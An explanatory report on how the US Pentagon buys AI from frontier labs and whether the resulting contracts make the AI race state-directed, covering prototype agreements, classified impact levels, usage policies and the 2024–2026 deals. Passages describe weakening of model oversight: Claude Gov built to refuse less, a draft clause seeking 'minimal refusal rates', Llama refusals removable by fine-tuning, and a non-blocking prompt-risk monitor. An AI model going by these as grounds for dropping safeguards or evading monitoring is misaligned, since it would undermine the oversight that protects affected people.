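# US defense contracts with frontier AI companies, and whether they make the AI race state-directed

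## How the US military buys AI, and what would count as state direction

Since late 2024, the US military and intelligence agencies have bought artificial intelligence from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). Their main military customer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The labs sell to the Pentagon both directly and through contractors such as Palantir, a data analytics company, and Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons.

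The labs were racing one another before these contracts. Customers, investors and rivals push them to train stronger models quickly, and would do so even if the Pentagon bought nothing. The contracts raise the question of whether the companies still control the race or the US government has begun to steer it. In 2026 that question became an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides what the military may do with a model. Judging such disputes requires some knowledge of how the Pentagon buys software. For example, a "$200 million contract" may commit the government to pay only about one percent of that sum.

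### Why one model can serve an office and a military staff

A lab trains a frontier model once, on a mix of text, code and images, and customers then supply their own documents and instructions. A model that can summarise insurance claims can also summarise field reports. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) describes the work the military had in mind, such as finding patterns in emails, procurement contracts and field manuals, and writing passable summaries in seconds. The Army had already used such models to draft purchasing documents and to turn presidential orders on aid to Ukraine into entries in its equipment-tracking system. Most of this is clerical work similar to what other large organisations do.

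The Pentagon has also used the same skills for intelligence work, applying Anthropic's technology to imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The labs now sell agents too, which can carry out a plan as well as propose one. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* illustrates the difference with holiday planning, where an ordinary chatbot suggests an itinerary and an agent books the hotel with your credit card. An agent can in principle also task a satellite, if someone connects it to the right system.

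Some labs offer special versions. OpenAI (2025) listed custom models for national security, "on a limited basis", among its government products. But the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the main purchases, described its policy as "commercial-first" when it announced agreements with four labs, meaning that it wanted what they already had (CDAO, 2025). Since the underlying technology is much the same for payroll and targeting, any distinction between the two uses has to come from contracts, network rules and law.

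### Four routes from a lab to the military

The best-known deals are prototype agreements, which are legally "other transactions". Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard terms. The regulation doesn't cover other transactions, so officials and the company negotiate their own terms. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, calls this starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The flexibility is meant to attract companies that dislike the government's special accounting systems, its claims on intellectual property and its slowness.

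The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines prototypes to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a finished chatbot qualifies if the military is trying it on a new task. The project must also meet at least one of four conditions. The easiest for a lab to meet is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" takes a significant part in the project. This means a company that has done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost-accounting standards for at least a year.

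A small pilot can be worth much more to a lab than the money attached to it, because it can lead to a production contract with no new competition. *Prototype Other Transactions*, from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, gives two conditions for this. The Pentagon must have chosen the participants competitively, and the prototype must have succeeded. Officials can declare success on one part of a project while the rest continues.

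GAO warns of weaker oversight of contractors' costs under other transactions, and it found that the Pentagon could not say how many of its prototypes had led to production. The Pentagon's commitments under these agreements still rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, and in 2025 both the defense secretary and the president ordered officials to prefer them for much of their buying. Missile and satellite programs use them too, so an AI lab signing one is poor evidence, on its own, that the state has singled AI out.

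A lab can also supply the military through a subcontract, without its own Pentagon contract. A prime contractor holds the agreement with the government and brings in other companies' products. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks this way, inside Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The lab's immediate customer is the prime contractor, which passes on the Pentagon's money and demands, and public records may show little of what the lab earns.

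The military can also get AI models through cloud companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run data centers for the government, some of them isolated for classified work, and a model installed there can use security approvals the cloud company already has. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* notes that Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models had approval for the highest classification level some months before OpenAI signed its own agreement with CDAO in June 2025.

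The most routine route is to buy from a price list. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, defines the schedule as a long-term contract through which agencies buy commercial goods from pre-approved vendors. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) reports that the ready-made terms save an agency months of negotiation. Being on the list does not guarantee sales. Under a newer OpenAI offer, due to start on 1 October 2026 and run for 27 months, agencies get half off the price of what they use, and GSA stresses that they have no minimum order and no commitment to spend.

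### What a $200 million award is worth

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) defines budget authority as money that Congress lets an agency commit. It defines an obligation as a legally binding commitment, such as a signed order, and an outlay as the payment itself. The figure in a headline is usually a fourth amount, the contract ceiling, which is the most that the government may spend under the agreement.

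Suppose the Pentagon gives an imaginary company, Lab A, a prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. Because the possible cost exceeds $100 million, the head of the contracting office must first state in writing that this kind of agreement is essential to the project's success. On the day of signing, the Pentagon obligates $2 million for initial work, while Lab A cites the $200 million figure in its press release.

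Four months later, an Army command wants an agent that reads maintenance logs and orders spare parts. CDAO writes a task order, a request for one defined piece of work, and lets several labs with similar agreements compete for it. Lab A wins at a price of $6 million, and the Pentagon obligates that sum. Binding commitments now total $8 million, or 4 percent of the ceiling. Lab A has still received little cash. It gets $1.5 million when it demonstrates a working version and the rest as it meets later milestones.

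Officials had also outlined a $10 million order for intelligence analysts, but dropped it. Lab A has no claim to that money, and the authority to spend it will lapse unless someone obligates it for another purpose in time. The Pentagon can order up to $192 million more before reaching the ceiling, but may never do so.

Once the maintenance agent works, the Pentagon can offer Lab A a production contract without reopening the competition. If that contract exceeds $100 million, a senior official must certify that it is essential to critical national security objectives and must notify the defense committees of Congress. The sums might start to approach the amount in the original headline only at this stage.

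OpenAI's real figures are much like Lab A's on its first day. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists OpenAI's prototype agreement at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated at award. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for this agreement, still showed about $2 million obligated as of the last official update on 31 March 2026. By then officials had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. The record covers only this agreement, so OpenAI may have earned more from the military through other contracts.

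Such gaps between a contract's ceiling and the money obligated are common in defense buying. The same day's notice listed a $2.18 billion ceiling for new cockpit electronics in Air Force training aircraft, with under $9 million obligated, and a $467 million Navy contract with nothing obligated until individual orders followed.

### Impact levels, authorizations and usage policies

A signed contract does not put a model on a military network. The Pentagon grades networks by impact level, according to how sensitive their data are and how much harm a leak would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency, or DISA, writes the rules for cloud companies, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) describes four levels:

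| Impact level | Data it may hold | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified data, including some that supports operations | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including data from national security systems | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 6 | Classified data up to secret | A separate secret network |

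Officials also speak of "level 7", which Breaking Defense explains as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

Approval takes two steps. If DISA judges a service secure enough for a given level, it grants a provisional authorization. The military organisation that wants to use the service must then accept the risk to its own data and grant an authority to operate. For level 4 and above, a part of the Pentagon must also sponsor the application, so a company cannot obtain approval on its own initiative. The authorization covers only that service. If a product runs on someone else's cloud and that cloud loses its approval, the product may lose its own.

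At Level 6, the provider must also run the service on dedicated equipment, separate from its other customers, and already hold a federal contract. Meeting all these requirements takes time and staff, which gives the first lab to enter an advantage and makes replacing a provider slow.

Security rules govern where a model runs. The company's usage policy lists forbidden uses of the model and binds customers through the contract. When OpenAI announced its June 2025 agreement, it said every use had to be consistent with its policies, and a company official told Breaking Defense that these ruled out developing or using weapons. The Pentagon has since pressed for a different term, "any lawful use," which lets the government use a model in any way the law permits, even if the company's policy forbids it.

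A company can enforce its usage policy only to the extent that it can notice breaches. A lab can watch for suspicious patterns on an ordinary cloud service, but it may see very little on a classified network. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a deadly American airstrike in Iran. A model's training can also limit its use, since the model may refuse a request that the contract allows. The company and the military can therefore bargain over refusals too.

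### Commercial racing and state-directed racing

In a commercial race, labs hurry to build stronger models because of customers, investors and rivals. The Pentagon can be one of those customers, even a demanding one, without making the race state-directed. The race becomes state-directed when labs hurry because a government sets the goals and the pace and penalizes refusal. The companies may still be private and profitable. They may even be enthusiastic, which makes state direction harder to detect because no one sees how a willing company would have responded to pressure.

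"Race" can mean a development race, in which labs compete to train stronger models, or a deployment race, in which companies and military units hurry to put existing models to use. A contract can speed up deployment without speeding up development. The eight companies the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May 2026 included Oracle and Amazon Web Services, whose role is largely to supply the computing power that models run on. A deadline for that work puts pressure on security reviewers and cloud engineers. It need not make the next training run happen sooner, and it could delay one if it drew scarce engineers away.

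The Pentagon could also pay a lab to train a model for some military skill, then never field it. And deployment can influence development. The lab can spend the revenue on chips and fix weaknesses that military users find when it builds its next model. If it expects to compete for orders, it also has a reason to have its best model ready in time. These effects are plausible, but a signed contract doesn't prove any of them. Better evidence would be a change to a training plan, budget or release date.

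### Five tests

Five questions help show where a deal falls between the two kinds of racing: who pays, who sets the goals, who sets the pace, who sets the limits on use, and what happens to a company that refuses. By the definition above, the goals, the pace and the consequences of refusing matter most. Money matters mainly as a means of pressure, and limits on use show who controls a model once it is built.

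Defense funding would count as state direction if a lab would have to train less, or later, without it. The right figures to compare with the lab's total income are obligations and payments. Breaking Defense calculated in June 2025 that even the full $200 million contract ceiling was 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI then claimed.

State direction of goals is harder to judge, because every large customer asks for things, and a bank that wants better spreadsheets is not directing the AI race. It would count as state direction if the Pentagon required a change in what a lab trained its main models to do, in a direction its other customers had not asked for. The contracts that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act let the labs receive military test data and briefings on missions and threats to inform development. They also refer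 to future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could use these provisions to shape development, but they don't establish that any lab changed a training run as a result. The labs can also influence the Pentagon, since the same contracts have them advise it on its AI strategy.

The test of pace is whether an order or contract changed a lab's schedule. If it made the lab start training earlier, shorten its safety testing or release a model sooner than planned, the state set the pace of development. If it made the lab deliver an existing model to a classified network by a set date, the state set only the pace of deployment. A government can also direct the pace by slowing a lab down, although it would not then be making the lab race.

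The government directs the limits on use if its terms override the company's usage policy when the two conflict. A contract clause allowing "any lawful use" would meet this test if it were enforced. Such a clause wouldn't make anyone train a model faster, so the government could direct limits on use without directing the pace of development.

A company that turns down a contract loses the sale. State direction requires the government to go further and penalize the company by canceling unrelated business, telling other contractors to drop it, or restricting what it may sell to anyone. The size of the threat matters as well as its legality, because a court may take months to lift a penalty, and by then other labs may have agreed to their own contract terms with that penalty in mind.

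## The partnerships of late 2024: Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI join defense contractors

Before the Pentagon signed its $200 million agreements with frontier labs in mid-2025, three labs had begun working with the military through other companies. On 4 November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors. Three days later, Anthropic announced that defense and intelligence users could run Claude inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. On 4 December, OpenAI joined Anduril to work on defenses against drones. No official had publicly threatened a lab at that point, so these deals are a fair sample of what the companies did when the government merely invited them or when they took the initiative themselves.

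### Llama, a model anyone can download

Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a computer needs to run it. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, or train it further, on data of their choice. Meta's terms of use banned using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but the company had few ways to enforce them on users it could not monitor.

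On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. In a second paper, two researchers at a Chinese aircraft maker with military ties described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

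The Chinese army probably gained little. The ChatBIT team used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training. But the researchers did not explain how they measured ChatBIT's performance, or say whether anyone had put it into service.

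Meta authorized the US military to use Llama one working day after telling Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named fourteen partner companies, including Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Deloitte. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, which fine-tunes models for government customers, was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' weak points. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* identifies this version as "Defense Llama". Projects like these take longer than a weekend to set up, so Meta had almost certainly decided on the change before the Reuters story, though the story may have hurried the announcement.

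Clegg justified the move largely by competition with China. He argued that China and other rivals were racing to build their own open models, and that the world would probably settle on one open standard, as it had with Linux and Android, so that standard should be American. This was also an argument for Meta's own product. Fortune (2024) counted thirteen uses of "open source" in the post and pointed out that Llama did not meet the definition just issued by the Open Source Initiative, which oversees the term. Some people in Washington doubted that companies should publish the weights of powerful models at all, and Meta could now answer them by pointing to a patriotic use for Llama.

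Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* called the announcement a shift away from Meta's acceptable use policy. Clegg listed no military uses that remained off limits. The post made governments responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law, and cited a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed. This approach is close to the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon later sought from other labs, though nobody is known to have pressed Meta for it. Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, and extended the offer to more allies in September 2025.

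### Meta's headset for soldiers

Meta's best-documented military work since then has been in hardware. On 29 May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced a range of headsets that would add information to a soldier's view of the battlefield and let the soldier control autonomous machines. The companies said in their release, carried by ASDNews as *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), that private capital had funded the work "without taxpayer support" and that reusing consumer technology would save the military billions of dollars. A SpaceWar news report linked the deal to politics, noting that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been visiting President Trump often and had changed the company's content moderation in ways that pleased Republicans.

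Janes reported that in September 2025 the Army gave prototype contracts to Anduril, with Meta as its partner, and to a start-up called Rivet, under its Soldier Borne Mission Command program. The program replaced a Microsoft headset project that could have cost up to $22 billion. Soldiers who tested Microsoft's headset had complained that it was heavy and made them nauseous.

By August 2026 the new headset was still a prototype. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) describes a first version built around glasses that Anduril developed with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley, with a night-vision bar that folds down over them. After Army Rangers tried it at Anduril's site in Seattle, Anduril decided the folding bar was unsuitable for night use and won the Army's approval for a new digital design. Anduril must deliver 170 prototypes of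 this second version to the Army. Tests are due to start in early 2027, and the Army might choose a winner and order production in fiscal 2028.

The Army sets the goals for the headset. It wants a display that soldiers will tolerate wearing, and its testers' complaints determine what gets redesigned. But none of this requires Meta to train a stronger Llama. Anduril seems to have more ambitious plans for frontier models than the Army does. Quay Barnett, who runs the work at Anduril, said that wearable frontier models could bring far more capability than the program originally called for, and that Anduril was spending its own research money on extras such as voice control. Meta received none of the $200 million agreements that CDAO signed with other labs in 2025, so its known defense role in 2026 consists of the headset partnership and the Llama models, which contractors adapt without its involvement.

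### Claude inside Palantir's classified cloud

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so it needed an approved environment for classified work, and Palantir had one. Anthropic and Palantir said on 7 November 2024 that customers could now use Claude 3 and 3.5 within Palantir's AI Platform, software that connects a model to an organisation's own records. A managed Amazon service ran the model, and Palantir hosted the whole system in an environment approved at Impact Level 6, the grade for secret data.

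Few companies held that approval. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that firms already skilled at government contracting had a head start as Washington hurried to adopt AI. The partnership gave Anthropic the benefit of Palantir's head start and let Palantir offer a leading model to its existing customers. Palantir said it was the first company to bring Claude into classified environments.

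The two companies proposed fairly ordinary uses, such as reviewing documents, finding patterns in large datasets and helping officials decide quickly while leaving the decisions to them. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, promoted the product by citing an insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, spoke of "responsible AI solutions" and better intelligence analysis. The announcement did not mention China. Anthropic was selling the same models to businesses, so the deal sped up deployment, but there is no sign that it changed a training schedule.

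Anthropic had already prepared its rules for such customers in mid-2024, when *Expanding access to Claude for government* set out contractual exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or to warn of possible military action. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

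Commercial Claude tended to refuse some requests involving classified material, which was sensible for a public chatbot but got in the way of intelligence work. Anthropic then built a separate family of models, Claude Gov, using feedback from its government customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less when they handle classified information, and are better at defense documents, at languages important to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic announced them in June 2025, after the Pentagon had been using them for about three months through the company's partners.

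The March 2025 start date comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon. The judge also set out, as undisputed fact, that before the dispute the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, had examined Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force at the time, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk.

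By January 2026, Anthropic had considerably loosened its 2024 terms. The version of its usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the 2026 dispute was about those two prohibitions.

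Claude Gov is the best evidence from this period that military customers influenced what a lab trained. They asked for changes that an insurer would not have wanted, such as fewer refusals to work with classified documents. Anthropic made these changes in a separate product for a paying customer, and it said that Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic redirected its main models or that the government had required it to make Claude Gov.

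### OpenAI drops its military ban and joins Anduril

OpenAI started with a stricter policy, which banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" by name until 10 January 2024. The company then rewrote the policy page without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version still prohibited users from harming people or working to "develop or use weapons", but no longer included the general ban on military use. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said that OpenAI wanted simpler principles. He later added that the company hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new wording would provide "the ability to have these discussions".

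Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about such risks with OpenAI researchers, said that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with flexibility and compliance with the law, and that much warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. Suchman considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command software.

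The Anduril deal of December 2024 fits Suchman's description fairly well. Anduril sells weapons and a software platform, Lattice, that combines information from sensors and machines. The companies planned to use OpenAI's models to help detect, assess and respond to drones and other aerial threats. According to their release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the models would quickly combine urgent data, reduce the load on human operators and improve their understanding of the situation. Anduril would supply its data on drone threats to train the models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's most significant push into defense so far.

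Six weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had repeated its ban on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and shooting down a drone destroys property. OpenAI could reply that its model would only inform the person or system that fires, and that the aim was to protect troops. That argument is reasonable for drones, which carry nobody, but the release also lists "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats to American forces. It offers "robust oversight" and protocols that emphasize trust and accountability, but names no forbidden uses, price, delivery date or military customer.

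The release is much more specific about China. It describes an accelerating race between the United States and China to lead in AI, and warns that if the United States falls behind, it may lose the technological edge its security has depended on for decades. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was milder in the same release, saying the company supported US-led efforts to make AI uphold democratic values.

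OpenAI has since stopped trying to limit its military work to defensive uses. In the classified contract it signed in early 2026, it kept a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The principles it published that July do not rule out offensive operations, on the grounds that the same capability can serve attack or defense. They allow some help with choosing targets if humans exercise "appropriate" judgment, which need not mean a human decision on each action. OpenAI banned all military use at the start of 2024 and had accepted a great deal of it within thirty months. It made the first and largest change to its rules before it had any defense contracts.

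### What each company could see and stop

The three technical routes gave the companies different kinds of control, at least on paper.

| | Llama | Claude | OpenAI with Anduril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On any machine the user chooses | In Palantir's approved environment, on Amazon's cloud | Within Anduril's defense systems; details unpublished |
| Who adapts it | Any user or contractor | Anthropic, for Claude Gov | The two companies, with Anduril's data |
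| What its maker can see | Nothing, unless a user reports it | No direct view of the Pentagon's use | Unpublished |
| Published limits on military use in 2024 | International law and government policy | A usage policy with exceptions for intelligence analysis | A general ban on harm and weapons |

Anthropic lost most of its usual oversight once Claude ran on classified networks, although in 2024 the hosted model had looked like by far the safest of the three for a lab concerned about misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a limited monitor in Claude Gov that scores how risky each prompt is, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy for military work is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could therefore see and stop little more of the Pentagon's use of Claude than Meta could with a downloaded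 copy of Llama.

Anthropic kept control of Claude's training, though, and therefore of its refusals, whereas a Llama user can fine-tune refusals away without permission. The Pentagon also needed Anthropic's consent to renew its contract and get new versions of Claude. Someone who has already downloaded Llama needs nothing further from Meta, which could stop publishing new versions but could not recall the old ones. Releasing an open model therefore gave Meta little ability to set limits on its use. It also made a dispute with the Pentagon unlikely, because the Pentagon could already take most of what it might have demanded.

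A lab learns more during development when it builds a joint product, because its engineers have to find out what the weapons maker wants the model to do. How much OpenAI could observe after delivery would depend on terms the companies did not publish.

### NSM-25 and the question of who moved first

On 24 October 2024, eleven days before Meta's announcement, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which the Trump administration later repealed. If a government order prompted the three deals, NSM-25 is the most likely one. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that Biden's executive order on AI, issued a year earlier, had required such a memorandum, so companies had good reason to expect it.

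The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins by acknowledging that the recent shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government". Biden warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors if agencies did not adopt the technology with "responsible speed". The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. The group had 210 days from the date of the memorandum to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, so that agencies could buy faster and companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Agencies were also told to speed up security approval for AI systems.

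Biden attached conditions to the government's own use of AI. A companion framework was to list prohibited uses and "high impact" ones that required testing, human oversight and ongoing monitoring. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to test at least two frontier models before release, if their makers agreed. None of these orders required a lab to sell anything to the military or to train a model sooner. The passages most likely to affect the pace of development concerned visas for AI specialists and faster permits for data centers and power lines, which would help a lab whether or not it took defense work.

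The dates suggest that the memorandum did not cause these partnerships. The working group did not have to exist until 23 November 2024, after Meta and Anthropic had announced their deals, and its recommendations were not due until May 2025. Anthropic held its clearance before the break of February 2026, so the 18 months of vetting must have begun by August 2024, before the memorandum. Anthropic had also written its intelligence exceptions by then, and OpenAI had dropped its military ban nine months before NSM-25 appeared. A week before the memorandum, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company was already seeking defense customers.

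Government agencies were also showing interest in OpenAI's tools. The Intercept found signs in January 2024 that military staff were using custom ChatGPT bots for paperwork, and the agency that analyses satellite imagery had talked openly about using ChatGPT to help its analysts. DARPA was planning cybersecurity work with OpenAI when the company rewrote its policy. This interest pointed to a large customer with money, and a company that changes its rules to win such a customer is responding to demand. OpenAI welcomed NSM-25 on the day it came out because it created the potential for more national security work, which suggests that official encouragement influenced how far the company would go next.

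On balance, the companies led by removing their own restrictions before the government required it. Officials showed interest, provided approved networks and, in NSM-25, promised easier purchasing. The companies were racing commercially with the government as a customer, and none of the three deals meets the tests of state direction on pace or refusal.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) said the United States saw AI as a global race, chiefly with China. Both Meta and the OpenAI-Anduril partnership cited that race to explain why the military should have their models. This was a good sales argument in 2024, but a company that presents its product as decisive in a contest between nations also gives officials a reason to treat a later refusal as a matter of national security.

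## The four prototype agreements of July 2025

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, began contracting directly with frontier labs. It gave OpenAI a prototype agreement in mid-June, and a CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks. On 14 July CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, and *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that all four ran for two years.

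The official notices for the labs are nearly identical. OpenAI was to develop prototypes for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work such as purchasing and personnel. Anthropic's notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, repeats OpenAI's almost word for word. The Pentagon obligated the same amount to each company at signing, just under $2 million. In August 2025 the federal record listed that sum as the full potential value of Anthropic's agreement, and the $200 million figure appeared only in the notice.

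CDAO seems to have secured four suppliers on similar terms and left most of the detail for later. If the government had wanted one particular thing from Google and another from xAI, it would probably have written that down. Federal records list the OpenAI and Anthropic awards as competed, which meets one of the two conditions for a later production contract without a new competition.

### What CDAO said it was buying

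Breaking Defense reported that CDAO wanted agents to do mundane tasks that people had done until then. The military already had access to ordinary chatbots through other channels. Headquarters staff could use several models through an Army service run by the company Ask Sage, and CDAO had built other models into data platforms such as Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting and intelligence software.

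The Pentagon had previously moved cautiously on generative AI. Breaking Defense recounted that a group called Task Force Lima studied the technology for almost 18 months before endorsing it as an area for investment. The office that signed the 2025 agreements had its own reasons to move quickly. Important posts there were vacant after the change of administration. There were also rumors that the Pentagon would cut the office or merge it with another, and a contract with the maker of ChatGPT was a good argument for keeping it.

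The labs also used the awards to win other government business. OpenAI and xAI launched government sales units alongside them. The award to xAI was the oddest of the four, because Musk had spent months in the White House cutting federal spending and had then fallen out with President Trump, who threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the new agreement would instead expand Musk's federal work.

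Neither side told the public much about the work. The Pentagon did not name the missions, according to Albon, though it had earlier spoken of using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, military campaigns and data collection. OpenAI's examples were milder. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* lists health care for service members, simpler data analysis and cyber defense.

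### What the contracts ask of the labs

Far more detail emerged in September 2026 from The Intercept's freedom of information suit. With help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their later amendments. The group has put the documents online. They need to be used with some care, because the Pentagon has since said it released at least two drafts by mistake.

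According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. The possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". This covers almost anything a military might do with software, so the Pentagon could request a wide range of work that it had not yet specified.

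All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, which covers the military test data and briefings described earlier. The data are benchmark datasets, collections of test problems used to measure how well a model does a job. The Pentagon may also share its plans for adopting AI with a lab. In return, the labs advise on strategy, provide access to their best models, and brief officials on how those models perform and where the technology is likely to go next.

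Some of the work is closer to consulting or teaching. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to run several seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy specialists from all four labs were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to an imagined situation. The labs also agreed to forecast the risks their future models might pose. These terms give the companies a voice in how the military uses AI, and suggest that CDAO thought it had a lot to learn from them.

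Under a later amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, the company will place engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. The amendment also extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. The engineers may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. Software companies often send engineers to large customers, where they learn what the customer finds lacking, and OpenAI's engineers would learn this from people planning real operations.

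The Intercept quotes Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, as saying that the contracts show engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract passages it quotes show close cooperation but do not mention targeting or killing. Goodfriend also sees a contradiction between the labs' promises not to build autonomous weapons and the contracts' references to "autonomous systems". That is less convincing, since the term also covers drones that carry supplies. Still, the contracts do not specify which kind of system the Pentagon had in mind, and it is reasonable to worry about that.

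### What the government blacked out

Officials later added deliverables, the items a company must hand over. The government removed their descriptions before releasing the documents, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality. The released documents therefore show the general promises of 2025 fairly clearly but omit most of the specific orders that followed. If the Pentagon did ask a lab to train something new, the request would most likely be in the withheld text.

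OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of that section's text. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. This does not prove that those companies accepted less oversight, because the proper comparison is with their contracts for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release.

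Another heading in the OpenAI amendment refers to testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the text under it is again removed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an earlier version defined these as OpenAI models designed for national security. That version also called for "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the signed contract has no such words. The February contract kept the heading, so OpenAI was to work on a special military version of its models in some form.

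The Intercept's account of the contracts also does not cover who owns the prototypes or who may reuse what the labs learn. Prototype agreements have no standard terms that would settle either question.

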